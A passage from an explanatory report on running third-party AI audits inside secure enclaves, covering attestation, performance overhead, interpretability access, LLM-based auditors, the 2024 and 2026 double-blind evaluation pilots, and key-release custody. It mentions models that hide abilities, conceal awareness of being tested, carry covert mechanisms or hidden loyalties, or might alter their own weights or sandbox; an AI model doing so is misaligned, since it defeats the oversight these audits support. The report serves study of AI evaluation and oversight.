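The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compression and to a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). But they also report 57.4 per cent for the enclave, excluding answers that the scoring program could not read. For the GPU, they mention 54.6 per cent without clearly explaining how it relates to the 58.9. If the 58.9 also excludes unreadable answers, the like-for-like gap is between 1.5 and 3.2 points rather than 7.5.

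Chance also affects results at this scale. The three machines without a GPU ran the same compressed model, but their MMLU scores range from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent because the model picks its words partly at random. With 500 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An attestation would have correctly certified any of the three scores as genuine. The toxicity figures for the enclave and the GPU differ by one reply in 500.

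Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with their own enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Newer hardware has improved on both. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported that confidential computing added about 1.5 per cent overhead in tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on four GPUs at once.

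### Letting the auditor look inside

A benchmark score from an enclave is still black-box evidence. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, Pour Demain's 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists things that such evidence cannot reliably detect: abilities that a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but didn't remove well enough. Apollo Research (2026) adds a model's awareness that it is being tested. Models do not always mention this awareness in their chain of thought, and when they don't, an auditor who sees only text will miss it.

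Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already made the general case for giving outside evaluators secure access to a model's internals. The 2026 architecture puts the model and the auditor's test together in an enclave and adds a standard interface between them. The auditor asks the interface for particular signals and never touches the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, name four kinds of access:

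- Activation capture copies the model's activations at each layer. An auditor could train a probe on them to detect lies, as Goyal and colleagues did.
- Representation steering changes the activations while the model runs, for example to weaken whatever represents "this is a test", and the auditor watches how the answers change. Apollo Research points to its use in evaluating Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.
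- Expert-routing analysis applies to models built partly from many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few work on each token. It shows which ones the model used.
- Input gradients help an auditor search for prompts that defeat the safeguards.

This is much more than grey-box access usually includes, but less than what Casper and colleagues meant by "de facto white-box" access, because it doesn't include fine-tuning. An auditor would need more access to test whether supposedly deleted knowledge comes back after a little extra training.

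Internal signals also carry far more information than a score. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so recording them all at 16 bits each produces about 260 kilobytes per token. Someone who could export that freely might learn a lot about how the model works. Pour Demain therefore routes everything that leaves the enclave through a controlled exit, which restricts and monitors what the auditor takes away. This suits analyses that finish inside the enclave. For example, the auditor could train a lie-detecting probe there and export only its error rate. It suits exploratory work less well, because a researcher who does not yet know what to look for will want the raw activations.

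The ICML paper uses a formal threat model to define what the architecture has to resist, then analyses the risks that remain. It claims that the exit limits how much of the model an auditor could extract, but does not claim that extraction is impossible. The underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but the layer made specially for evaluations is a concrete design that still has to be implemented and tested. Until then it is hard to know whether the limit would be set in the right place, because that depends on how much an attacker can infer from the signals that do get out. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently among the parties, in the hope of persuading more developers to take part.

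### Why interpretability tools run slower in an enclave

In a technical brief, Pour Demain measured how much confidential computing slows this kind of access on a large model. It ran GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with vLLM, a common program for running language models. Confidential computing added 6.7 per cent to the time for ordinary serving and 33.4 per cent to the time with vllm-lens attached.

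McCann-Sayles and Verma report these figures on the site of Tinfoil, the company whose platform Pour Demain used, so the publisher has a commercial interest in the results. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a page for an event in Brussels, gives 5 to 7 per cent for a 744-billion-parameter model. This figure is hardly independent, because the speaker, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, did the research at Pour Demain before moving to OpenMined in September. Still, the explanation for the gap is specific enough for others to test.

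A GPU gets its instructions from the computer's main processor, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. vllm-lens inserts small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, but a replayed recording skips that code, so the tool has to switch recording off and send every instruction separately. Confidential computing leaves the GPU's own calculations at full speed but encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the processor, which slows these extra exchanges.

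The Tinfoil post separates the causes in a set of timings, apparently from a different model:

| How the model ran | Confidential computing off | On | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The middle row involves no interpretability tool but already shows most of the effect. Encryption added about 0.05 seconds with recording on and 0.53 seconds with it off.

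These percentages compare each way of running the model inside an enclave with the same way outside one, so they understate the total slowdown for the auditor. Switching off recording more than tripled the time even without encryption. On these timings, an answer with vllm-lens in an enclave takes nearly five times as long as an ordinary answer outside one, and the enclave does not cause most of that delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could switch off recording only for the layers under study. Nobody has done this yet, according to their post, but it would also help auditors working outside enclaves.

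Other measurements of confidential GPUs differ on the size of the overhead but mostly attribute it to moving data. The Blackwell tests found an overhead of about 3 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, twice the figure for four, because GPUs that share a model have to encrypt their traffic with one another. The testers recommend using no more GPUs than the model needs. Phala, another vendor, found much larger losses on NVIDIA's B300 chips: 13 to 22 per cent for conventional models, depending on the configuration, and up to 25 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. Phala also attributes the loss to moving data rather than computing, and says faster chips make the relative loss worse because they speed up everything except the encrypted data path. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower GPU and about 26 per cent on the B300. For the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU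 Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

The 1.5 per cent figure is for machines configured to keep overhead low. An audit team setting up its first enclave should probably expect overhead closer to Phala's numbers. Even those are tiny compared with the 48-fold difference in the Cambridge prototype, and *Double Blind Evals* cites earlier enclave pilots as evidence that computing overhead is no longer the main bottleneck. According to the same paper, evaluations of models with trillions of parameters will need clusters of many protected machines, which are harder to engineer than one machine with eight GPUs.

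### A language model as the auditor

Much of what embedded evaluators examine is in a company's records rather than in the model. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes having an open-weight language model in an enclave read these records in place of a person. The idea builds on Trusted Capable Model Environments, a 2025 proposal by Shumailov and colleagues in which a capable model takes the place of a trusted intermediary between two parties that distrust each other. The model keeps no memory between tasks, and the environment limits its inputs and outputs.

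A language model in an enclave is much faster than cryptographic methods and can follow a loosely worded instruction. Secure multi-party computation can in principle evaluate any function, but somebody has to specify the function formally, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like "is this conversation about work?"

Both parties first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the steps and the permitted outputs. A step is either a short program, which both sign word for word, or an instruction to a named model. Each side then encrypts its data to the enclave, which runs the plan and releases only the permitted outputs. In the demonstration, a user uploads her own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations concern work. The enclave checks that the question is within the agreed scope, has the model sort the conversations, screens the result for personal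 information, and releases only totals. It withholds any count for a group smaller than three.

One proposed use is monitoring customers who have asked for zero data retention. A developer that keeps no logs can check only one request at a time, so it may miss a series of requests that look harmless individually but are dangerous together. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes that the developer keep encrypted logs, with the key inside the enclave. The developer could then search for attempts to make biological weapons, for example, but the enclave would reject a search for customers' political views. The post acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, because the logs exist and a security failure could expose them.

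The other use is a recurring audit. An evaluator with broad access to a company, like METR's team at Anthropic, would work out which questions are worth asking, such as whether the company trains its models on their chains of thought. The evaluator would turn each question into an automatic check that reads the relevant records and releases a small answer, perhaps one bit a week. This could make an embedded assessment much less work to repeat. The evaluator would still have to return from time to time, because a check covers only the records it receives and can't rule out activity elsewhere in the company. On each visit, the evaluator would confirm that the checks are still connected to the company's live systems and look for new questions.

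*Auditor-in-a-Box* includes an appeals procedure for wrong verdicts. It assumes that if the model flags something innocent, some fact would clear it up, and the accused party has every incentive to supply that fact. That party can correct the data, for example if a misspelling triggered the flag, or propose a second question whose answer explains the first answer. The enclave evaluates either kind of appeal under rules that the parties have signed. A public log records failed attempts, so others can see if someone keeps trying small changes until the flag disappears. Because appeals are available, the parties can set the model to flag too much rather than too little.

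This seems optimistic, because the fact that would clear the company may be something an engineer remembers but never wrote down. Misses are a bigger problem, because the company has no reason to appeal a verdict in its favour and the auditor cannot see the records. A more sensitive model will miss less, but *Auditor-in-a-Box* does not report the error rates needed to estimate how much less.

Dishonest inputs are the most serious weakness. Private records could contain text written to mislead the model, and because the model is open, the party submitting them can test that text on its own copy beforehand. The plan could name several models and have the enclave choose one at random, or each side could add a private filter that the other cannot study. Since neither side would have read the other's filter code, the enclave would have to restrict what the filters can do and how much they can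 output. A reader of the post objected that a party submitting its own data can tamper with it first, and preferred to have the enclave connect to the source. Attestation would not reveal the tampering, since an enclave can process a doctored record correctly.

The prototype runs complete plans in a real enclave on Tinfoil's platform, but it is a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, a restart may erase everything, and nobody with a motive to cheat has tried to break it. *Auditor-in-a-Box* does not report running costs.

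### What still gets out

The three designs protect somewhat different things, and each has to let something out to be useful.

| | Attestable Audits | Pour Demain | Auditor-in-a-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the auditor | weights | weights | the company's records |
| Hidden from the company | questions and test program | the auditor's test materials | the auditor's private inputs, but not the signed plan |
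| Leaves the enclave | one result, and later the replies to users | filtered internal signals and results | a verdict, and short notes on successful appeals |
| Measured cost | about 48 times a GPU | 6.7%, or 33.4% with interpretability tools | none published |

What the company cannot see matters for tests it might prepare for. In *Attestable Audits*, the developer never sees the test program. A company that signs an *Auditor-in-a-Box* plan knows exactly which steps will run on its records and can arrange the records accordingly, so the design suits routine checks better than surprise ones.

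A simple calculation puts an upper limit on what the results can carry. If an enclave releases $n$ answers and each has $k$ possible values, it reveals at most

$$n \log_2 k$$

bits. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it carries about 9 bits. A weekly yes or no adds up to 52 bits a year. The compressed Llama model is about 32 billion bits, so nobody is going to smuggle it out through scores. The activations for a single token, on the other hand, come to about 2 million bits, and this is why Pour Demain needs a controlled exit and Attestable Audits can manage with a simpler rule.

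In Attestable Audits, the auditor writes the program that produces $R$, and the developer has not read it. A malicious program could put something other than a score into $R$. The sandbox protects the enclave's software from that program but does not check what $R$ represents, so the developer relies on the regulator to read the code or on a strict limit on the length of $R$.

A few bits can be enough to reveal an important secret. The same reader of *Auditor-in-a-Box* imagined a model with a hidden loyalty that raises a false alarm only if the company uses a particular training technique. The company would win its appeal, but the alarm would already have revealed that it uses the technique. The reader suggested a majority vote among five models from five auditing firms in five countries, so that at least three would have to collude.

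Information can also leak to the developer. If the auditor runs the same hidden questions on a series of slightly altered versions of a model, the developer can see from each score whether the last change helped. It can use this to tune the model to the test without seeing the questions, so the auditor needs to limit repeat audits or keep replacing the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues identify one leak that their design leaves open. Once the model is in service, users can send it prompts designed to extract information about it. The enclave hides the weights from users and guarantees that the replies come from the audited model, but the replies can still reveal information about the model.

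## Pilots between developers and outside evaluators, 2024 and 2026

The prototypes showed that an enclave can run an audit of an openly available model, but not whether a company would put secret weights into an enclave or whether an evaluator would trust it with unused test questions. In 2024, OpenMined and its partners tried the arrangement with public weights and public test questions. In 2026, Google supplied a proprietary model, and two outside evaluators supplied questions that Google had not seen.

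Both rounds used PySyft, open-source software that OpenMined has been developing since 2017. It passes proposed code between two organisations that share an enclave, records their approvals, and runs the code only after both have approved. Much of the work has gone into dull problems that can still stop a project, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. For example, two organisations have to connect without opening new holes in their firewalls, and they may be running different versions of the software.

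### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

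Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its asset and controlled access to it. The enclave was a separate machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation.

A researcher from either organisation could propose an evaluation by writing code using mock versions of the model and dataset, then submitting it with rules for its inputs and outputs and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real model and data to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Both sides could review every action in a shared log.

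The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, agreeing on what to run. The researchers attributed the technical time to immature code, which they said more engineering would speed up. They were more interested in the time people spent reaching agreement, which they offered as a baseline for later trials to improve on.

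The trial also turned up several obstacles:

- The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a proprietary model.
- The participants had to deal with a lot of low-level security detail. They asked for something simpler, like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.
- Larger evaluations would need clusters of GPUs. Somebody would have to schedule the work and negotiate who pays, and the timing of traffic between the GPUs might reveal proprietary information.

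This trial involved no confidential assets, so it could not test whether either organisation trusted the system enough to use it. OpenMined itself now says the trial gave useful feedback but missed the main milestone, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential.

### A proprietary model and unused prompts

Google announced the next attempt on 27 August 2026. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies, and the second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen its test questions to a student who has seen an exam in advance.

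Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, describes pilot projects in *The Launch of AVERI* as a way to produce a first example that others can then scale up. AVERI does not aim to become a regular auditor itself. Brundage was also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that proposed the four assurance levels.

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists it as a model with closed weights and dates the preview version to June 2025, so it was about a year old at the time of the pilots. Google had introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The weights were secret, unlike GPT-2's, but a leak would presumably have hurt Google much less than a leak of its best model's weights. The pilots therefore don't show whether a developer would put its most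 valuable weights into an enclave.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) present as an industry standard for assessing the risk and reliability of AI products. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, keeps some prompts in reserve to replace old ones. The pilot's prompts came from this reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

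Sending reserve prompts through an ordinary API would in a sense have used them up. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can reuse them.

Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues give far less detail about this evaluation than about AVERI's.

The differences from the 2024 trial are easiest to see side by side:

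| | 2024 | 2026, with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test | five rows of a public biology dataset | unused AILuminate prompts |
| GPU | one NVIDIA H100 | one NVIDIA H100 |
| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Who received the output | the researcher who proposed the test | AVERI |

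The 2026 enclave ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for processing data that several parties want to keep from one another. MLCommons had already used it to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models. Google sent the uncompressed Gemini weights into the enclave at start-up, so this evaluation did not need the compression step that complicated the Cambridge results.

### The procedure, step by step

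Trask and colleagues describe a general procedure for these evaluations:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to download.
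5. Each uploads its real asset and its code, in which it may have redacted some parts.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with proof that the redacted parts call only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

Mock models and tests help the evaluator write a program for a model it cannot examine. A mock model might return the same invented sentence for any prompt, in the format the real model uses. A mock test might have the right columns but made-up questions. Each side can then find its programming mistakes before using anything secret. Mocks are optional because many language models have a standard interface, and the developer can name the one it uses.

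In this order, the real weights and questions enter the enclave before the two sides have finished reviewing each other's code. That is safe only if PySyft reliably blocks unapproved code, so both sides must check the hash of the enclave's software, including PySyft, before they upload anything.

### How to approve code with parts blacked out

Enclaves can already solve simpler versions of this problem. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to reveal their bank balance. They can agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks that the enclave has loaded this program, then enters their balance. Both can read the whole program because none of it needs to be secret.

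An AI evaluation is harder because the programs are secret too. The code that runs a model may reveal how the developer designed it, and the grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But if the evaluator cannot read the developer's code, that code might copy the prompts and send them out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' proposed solution lets a developer redact a section of its code, provided that the section calls only functions from an agreed allow-list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this when a party submits code. The approach relies on the fact that any program is made of smaller operations, which at some level are too basic to contain trade secrets. Public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX supply thousands of these, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The developer only needs to hide which operations it uses and in what order.

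In symbols, let $A$ be the allow-list and $F(c)$ the set of functions that a redacted section $c$ calls. The tool accepts the section only if

$$F(c) \subseteq A.$$

If nothing in $A$ can send data out of the enclave, or write it where other software would send it out, then $c$ cannot do so either. A redacted section that multiplies and adds arrays would pass. One that also tried to open a network connection would fail, and the evaluator could tell without seeing the section.

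The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way, but its list of permitted functions has to be stricter. The evaluator's results are meant to leave the enclave, so these functions must also be unable to reveal the developer's secrets through those results.

An allow-list controls where data can go, but it does much less to limit what the hidden code calculates. A dishonest developer could use only permitted arithmetic to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often than the commercial version does. The prompts would stay private, but the score would be misleading. Trask and colleagues expect the method to give both sides confidence in the truth and privacy of the result, but the argument from the allow-list supports privacy much better than truth.

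### Who saw the answers and who could stop the run

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers in either evaluation, according to OpenMined, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

In the Cambridge design, an attestation ties the score to the program that calculated it. AVERI's staff graded the answers after they had left the enclave, so the attestation could cover only how the answers were produced. Anyone relying on the grades has to trust AVERI's judgement. That may be a sensible trade-off, since people can interpret an ambiguous answer about self-harm or explosives better than a simple scoring program can.

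AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's summary of an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens. The public can learn how the evaluation worked but not how well Gemini did, because the partners published no safety score. Trask and colleagues also don't give the number of prompts, the running time or the price.

One advantage of leaving out the score is that a developer can't pick its best result to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the best result. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Hiding the questions would not prevent this, because a developer could still test 27 versions in an enclave, learn all the scores and advertise only the highest,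 unless it had agreed in advance to disclose every run.

Under the general procedure, the only special power of the party that launches an enclave is to switch it off. Trask and colleagues do not say who launched the enclave for the pilots, but Google owned the machines, so it could presumably have stopped a run either way. Doing so would have delayed or prevented the evaluation without revealing AVERI's prompts, because the chip destroys its memory key when the enclave stops. Google also could not have stopped a run because the model was doing badly, since it could not read the answers.

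### Where the pilots fell short of the design

The most serious gap was that Gemini still used some proprietary code, and AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine all of it to an allow-list. To remove that code, Google would have had to rewrite the way Gemini runs so that it used only functions from open-source libraries, and the partners decided this was too much engineering for the project. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew about the gap and accepted it.

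That code was part of the software that handled AVERI's prompts after decryption. The attestation covered Google's Gemini software, so a hash recorded which version ran. But AVERI could not tell from the hash everything that version would do. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through a channel inside the machine rather than over a network. This is a reasonable precaution, but does not prove the server had no other way to send data out.

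AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the hashes, because the builds were not reproducible. For the attestation, it had to rely on the source code and expected hashes that Google publishes, and on an outside party's validation of the build process.

The design also lets each participant verify the chip's report without relying on a central service, but the 2026 pilots used Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. The checking was more independent in the 2024 trial, because Microsoft and NVIDIA were neither the developer nor the evaluator. In 2026 the developer, the cloud provider and the verifier were all part of Google, which matters a good deal for who holds which key.

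The pilots offer real protection against prompts ending up in an API log and then getting into training data by mistake, because the prompts never passed through Google's ordinary servers in readable form. They offer less protection against a developer that sets out to cheat, because Google wrote the code that AVERI could not read, built the operating system and vouched for the attestation.

Isaac and colleagues say flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Given the qualifications in the technical report, it would be more accurate to say that Google could not see them unless some of its own software misbehaved in a way that AVERI could not check.

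Trask and colleagues also do not describe any comparison between the weights in the enclave and those Google served to the public. There is no particular reason to think they differed, but a customer using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not confirm from the pilots that AVERI had evaluated the same model.

NVIDIA's figure of under 5 per cent for computing overhead also comes from outside the pilots, in a 2023 blog post. The account of the 2024 trial likewise cited such a figure from elsewhere. Nobody has published how much the enclave slowed Gemini.

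Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might eventually help evaluate very advanced models. They speculate that if such a model tried to alter its own weights or the sandbox around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. The attestation they describe wouldn't ensure this, because it measures software as it loads. Catching such a change would require measuring the software throughout the test.

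### AVERI's verdict

MINT Research reports that Tryens sees the pilot as a workable middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. She argues that new rules call for secure and private audits without specifying how to conduct them, and that policymakers should be ambitious about requiring deep access. An Illinois law that AVERI supported will require large AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries.

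The pilot supports her point about privacy, within the limits above. It is weaker evidence about deep access, because AVERI had only black-box access. Trask and colleagues list activation probing and steering among the reasons evaluators ask for weights, but evaluators tried neither in the pilots.

All the available accounts of the pilots come from participants or rely on what participants wrote. The technical report has 30 authors. Half list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also lists OpenMined, and four belong to AVERI. Google also funded PySyft early on, though OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the work from the early prototypes through these pilots.

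Brundage said on X that AVERI took no payment for the evaluation. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although it accepts API credits from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay for audits through a common fund, or that companies could pay their auditors but not choose them. Both are ways to avoid a familiar problem in financial auditing, where the audited company is also the customer. The participants listed the pilots' technical failings, which gives some reason to trust their account, but an outside security review would be better evidence.

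### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not computing. They want the process to become standard enough that organisations can rely on it as easily as people rely on the browser padlock, an idea that goes back to the 2024 call.

The published evidence for this conclusion is thin. Trask and colleagues refer back to the 2024 trial, where human work did take up 96 per cent of the time. But almost any amount of discussion would outweigh the time it takes to run GPT-2 on five rows of data. If the same discussion had come before a ten-hour evaluation, it would have accounted for about 4 per cent of the total:

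$$\frac{26.9}{26.9 + 600} \approx 0.04$$

The 28 minutes also did not include the legal work. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* lists the time each organisation needed for internal approvals among the things to assess, but reports only the length of the call. No timings have been published for 2026. The conclusion may well be right, since a company has good reason to involve its lawyers and security staff before it puts proprietary weights into a new system, and OpenMined thanks Google's legal and security staff for their work on the pilots. But it is best treated as the participants' experience, because nobody has yet measured it.

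Repeat evaluations should take less human work. Two organisations that have already signed an agreement and approved a program could reuse both for the next set of prompts and review only what had changed. They would save less work if the model's code changed often, because each new version would need another review.

Engineering was also a bottleneck. The partners left proprietary code in the enclave because rewriting it would have taken too long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but much larger models need clusters, which would add to the work. Trask and colleagues' next milestone is to support such clusters and hide the model's architecture from the evaluator. The need to hide the architecture was already known from the 2024 trial.

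## Who holds which key

In Google's pilot, one company owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. How much that matters depends on which keys protect the weights and the test questions, and on what each key holder could do alone. A key custodian is the party that holds a key or decides when to release it.

### The keys an audit depends on

| Key | Who normally holds it | What the holder could do alone |
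|---|---|---|
| The chip's signing key | the chip, and nobody should be able to read it out | sign a false report of which software is running |
| The maker's certification key | the chip maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | certify a fake chip, so that its reports look genuine |
| The enclave's memory key | the chip, until the enclave stops | decrypt whatever they could copy from the enclave's memory |
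| The weights key | the developer, or a key store it has chosen | decrypt the weights, given an encrypted copy |
| The questions key | the auditor | decrypt the test questions, given an encrypted copy |
| The software signing key | whoever builds the enclave's software | pass off an altered version as approved, if the check relies on a signature and not on a known hash |
| The verifier's signing key | whoever runs the checking service | declare an ordinary machine a genuine enclave to anyone who relies on the verdict |

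A chip maker could misuse its certification key to vouch for a fake chip, but the weights or questions would still have to be sent to that chip. The cloud provider is best placed to send them there, so Trask and colleagues treat collusion between the two companies as the main risk. No person holds the key that encrypts the enclave's memory. The enclave's software also encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

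A verifier may sign a verdict that relies on another company's findings. When Intel's checking service receives evidence about an NVIDIA GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA, checks the certificate on the reply, and copies NVIDIA's findings into the verdict that Intel signs. A checker can avoid the remote service by running a local verifier, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values.

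Some audits don't need a long-lived key for the model weights. In the Cambridge prototype and in PySyft's procedure, each owner checks the enclave and then sends its asset over a connection encrypted for that session. A long-lived key is useful when the encrypted weights are kept in storage and machines start and stop often, because each new machine must be able to decrypt the same file.

### Releasing a key to an attested enclave

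A key release policy is a rule that allows a decryption key to be released only to an enclave whose attestation matches approved values. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic set out a design for this in June 2025. The design relies on a key management system (KMS), a server that stores keys and performs only a few permitted operations with them.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, after which they can sit in ordinary cloud storage. The KMS holds the key.
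2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the KMS. It has no network access of its own, so programs on the host machine carry the traffic.
3. The enclave sends its attestation, which includes a temporary public key.
4. The KMS checks the attestation, encrypts the weights key to that public key, and sends it back.

Owners commonly use two layers of encryption. Let $W$ be the weights, $k$ the key that encrypts them, $K$ a second key that stays in the KMS, and $p$ the enclave's temporary public key. The storage holds

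$$E_k(W) \quad\text{and}\quad E_K(k),$$

where $E_k(W)$ means "$W$ encrypted with $k$". The enclave sends $E_K(k)$ to the KMS, which decrypts it and returns $E_p(k)$. A thief who copies the storage gets both files but can't open either without $K$.

NVIDIA's reference architecture covers a company that wants to run its model on a customer's premises. In an audit, the auditor would take the customer's place as the owner of the data. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work among more parties:

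1. The model provider builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the policy. It loads the keys and the policy into an on-premises KMS.
2. The platform operator, who runs the machines, configures one and launches the image.
3. A verifier sends a nonce. Software in the enclave collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own measurements, all tied to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects disabled security features and revoked certificates as well as unexpected software.
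5. A key broker, which is part of the KMS, confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key over a secure channel.
6. The software decrypts the model in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

Someone also has to decide which values to approve. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner defines them and a separate "key-release authority" maintains them. In a second version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, for software that runs in containers, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register them. This gives the operator considerable power, since anyone who can add a hash to the approved list can have the key sent to software they choose.

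Anyone who can edit the policy can get the key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic state explicitly. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider could add themselves to the policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs under the title *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. It argues that stealing weights from such a system requires breaking the same protections that secure users' queries, but this is true only if nobody can get the key by editing the policy.

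Leaving aside flaws in the enclave and its software, a party can read the stored weights if

$$C \wedge (K \vee E \vee F),$$

where $C$ means it has a copy of the encrypted weights, $K$ that it can take the key from the store, $E$ that it can edit the policy, and $F$ that it can produce false evidence that the store accepts. The choice of custodian mostly decides who has $K$ and $E$.

A key-release policy can also be too broad. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes machines where one attestation covers many programs running side by side. A policy based on the attestation alone would let any program on the machine fetch another's secrets, so the company had to give each program a verifiable identity. An auditor who is told that "only attested software gets the key" therefore needs to ask how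 much software one attestation covers.

The custodian also has to keep key-release policies up to date. If a version of the enclave is retired because of a security flaw but its hash stays on the approved list, that version can still obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every key release and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline until somebody needs it. Keeping it offline should be easier for an audit on agreed dates than for a public service.

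### The Weight Custody Manifest

The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as a pre-1.0 open specification. It puts the release conditions in a signed file that travels with the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may unlock them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian both sign the manifest, which can also link to a separate signature showing who published the model. The custodian runs the key broker, which must be set up in advance to trust a specific manifest. Otherwise someone could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it as valid.

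Permission expires unless the enclave renews it at set intervals. If it expires, the software must stop serving the model and wipe its key. With daily renewal, the enclave could keep running for up to a day after the developer withdraws permission. Hourly renewal would cut that to an hour, but the audit would then stop if the broker failed for more than an hour. Expiry also requires a clock that the operator cannot turn back and software that erases the key from memory. Siddique acknowledges that the reference code, which is in Python, cannot by itself establish that the key has been erased.

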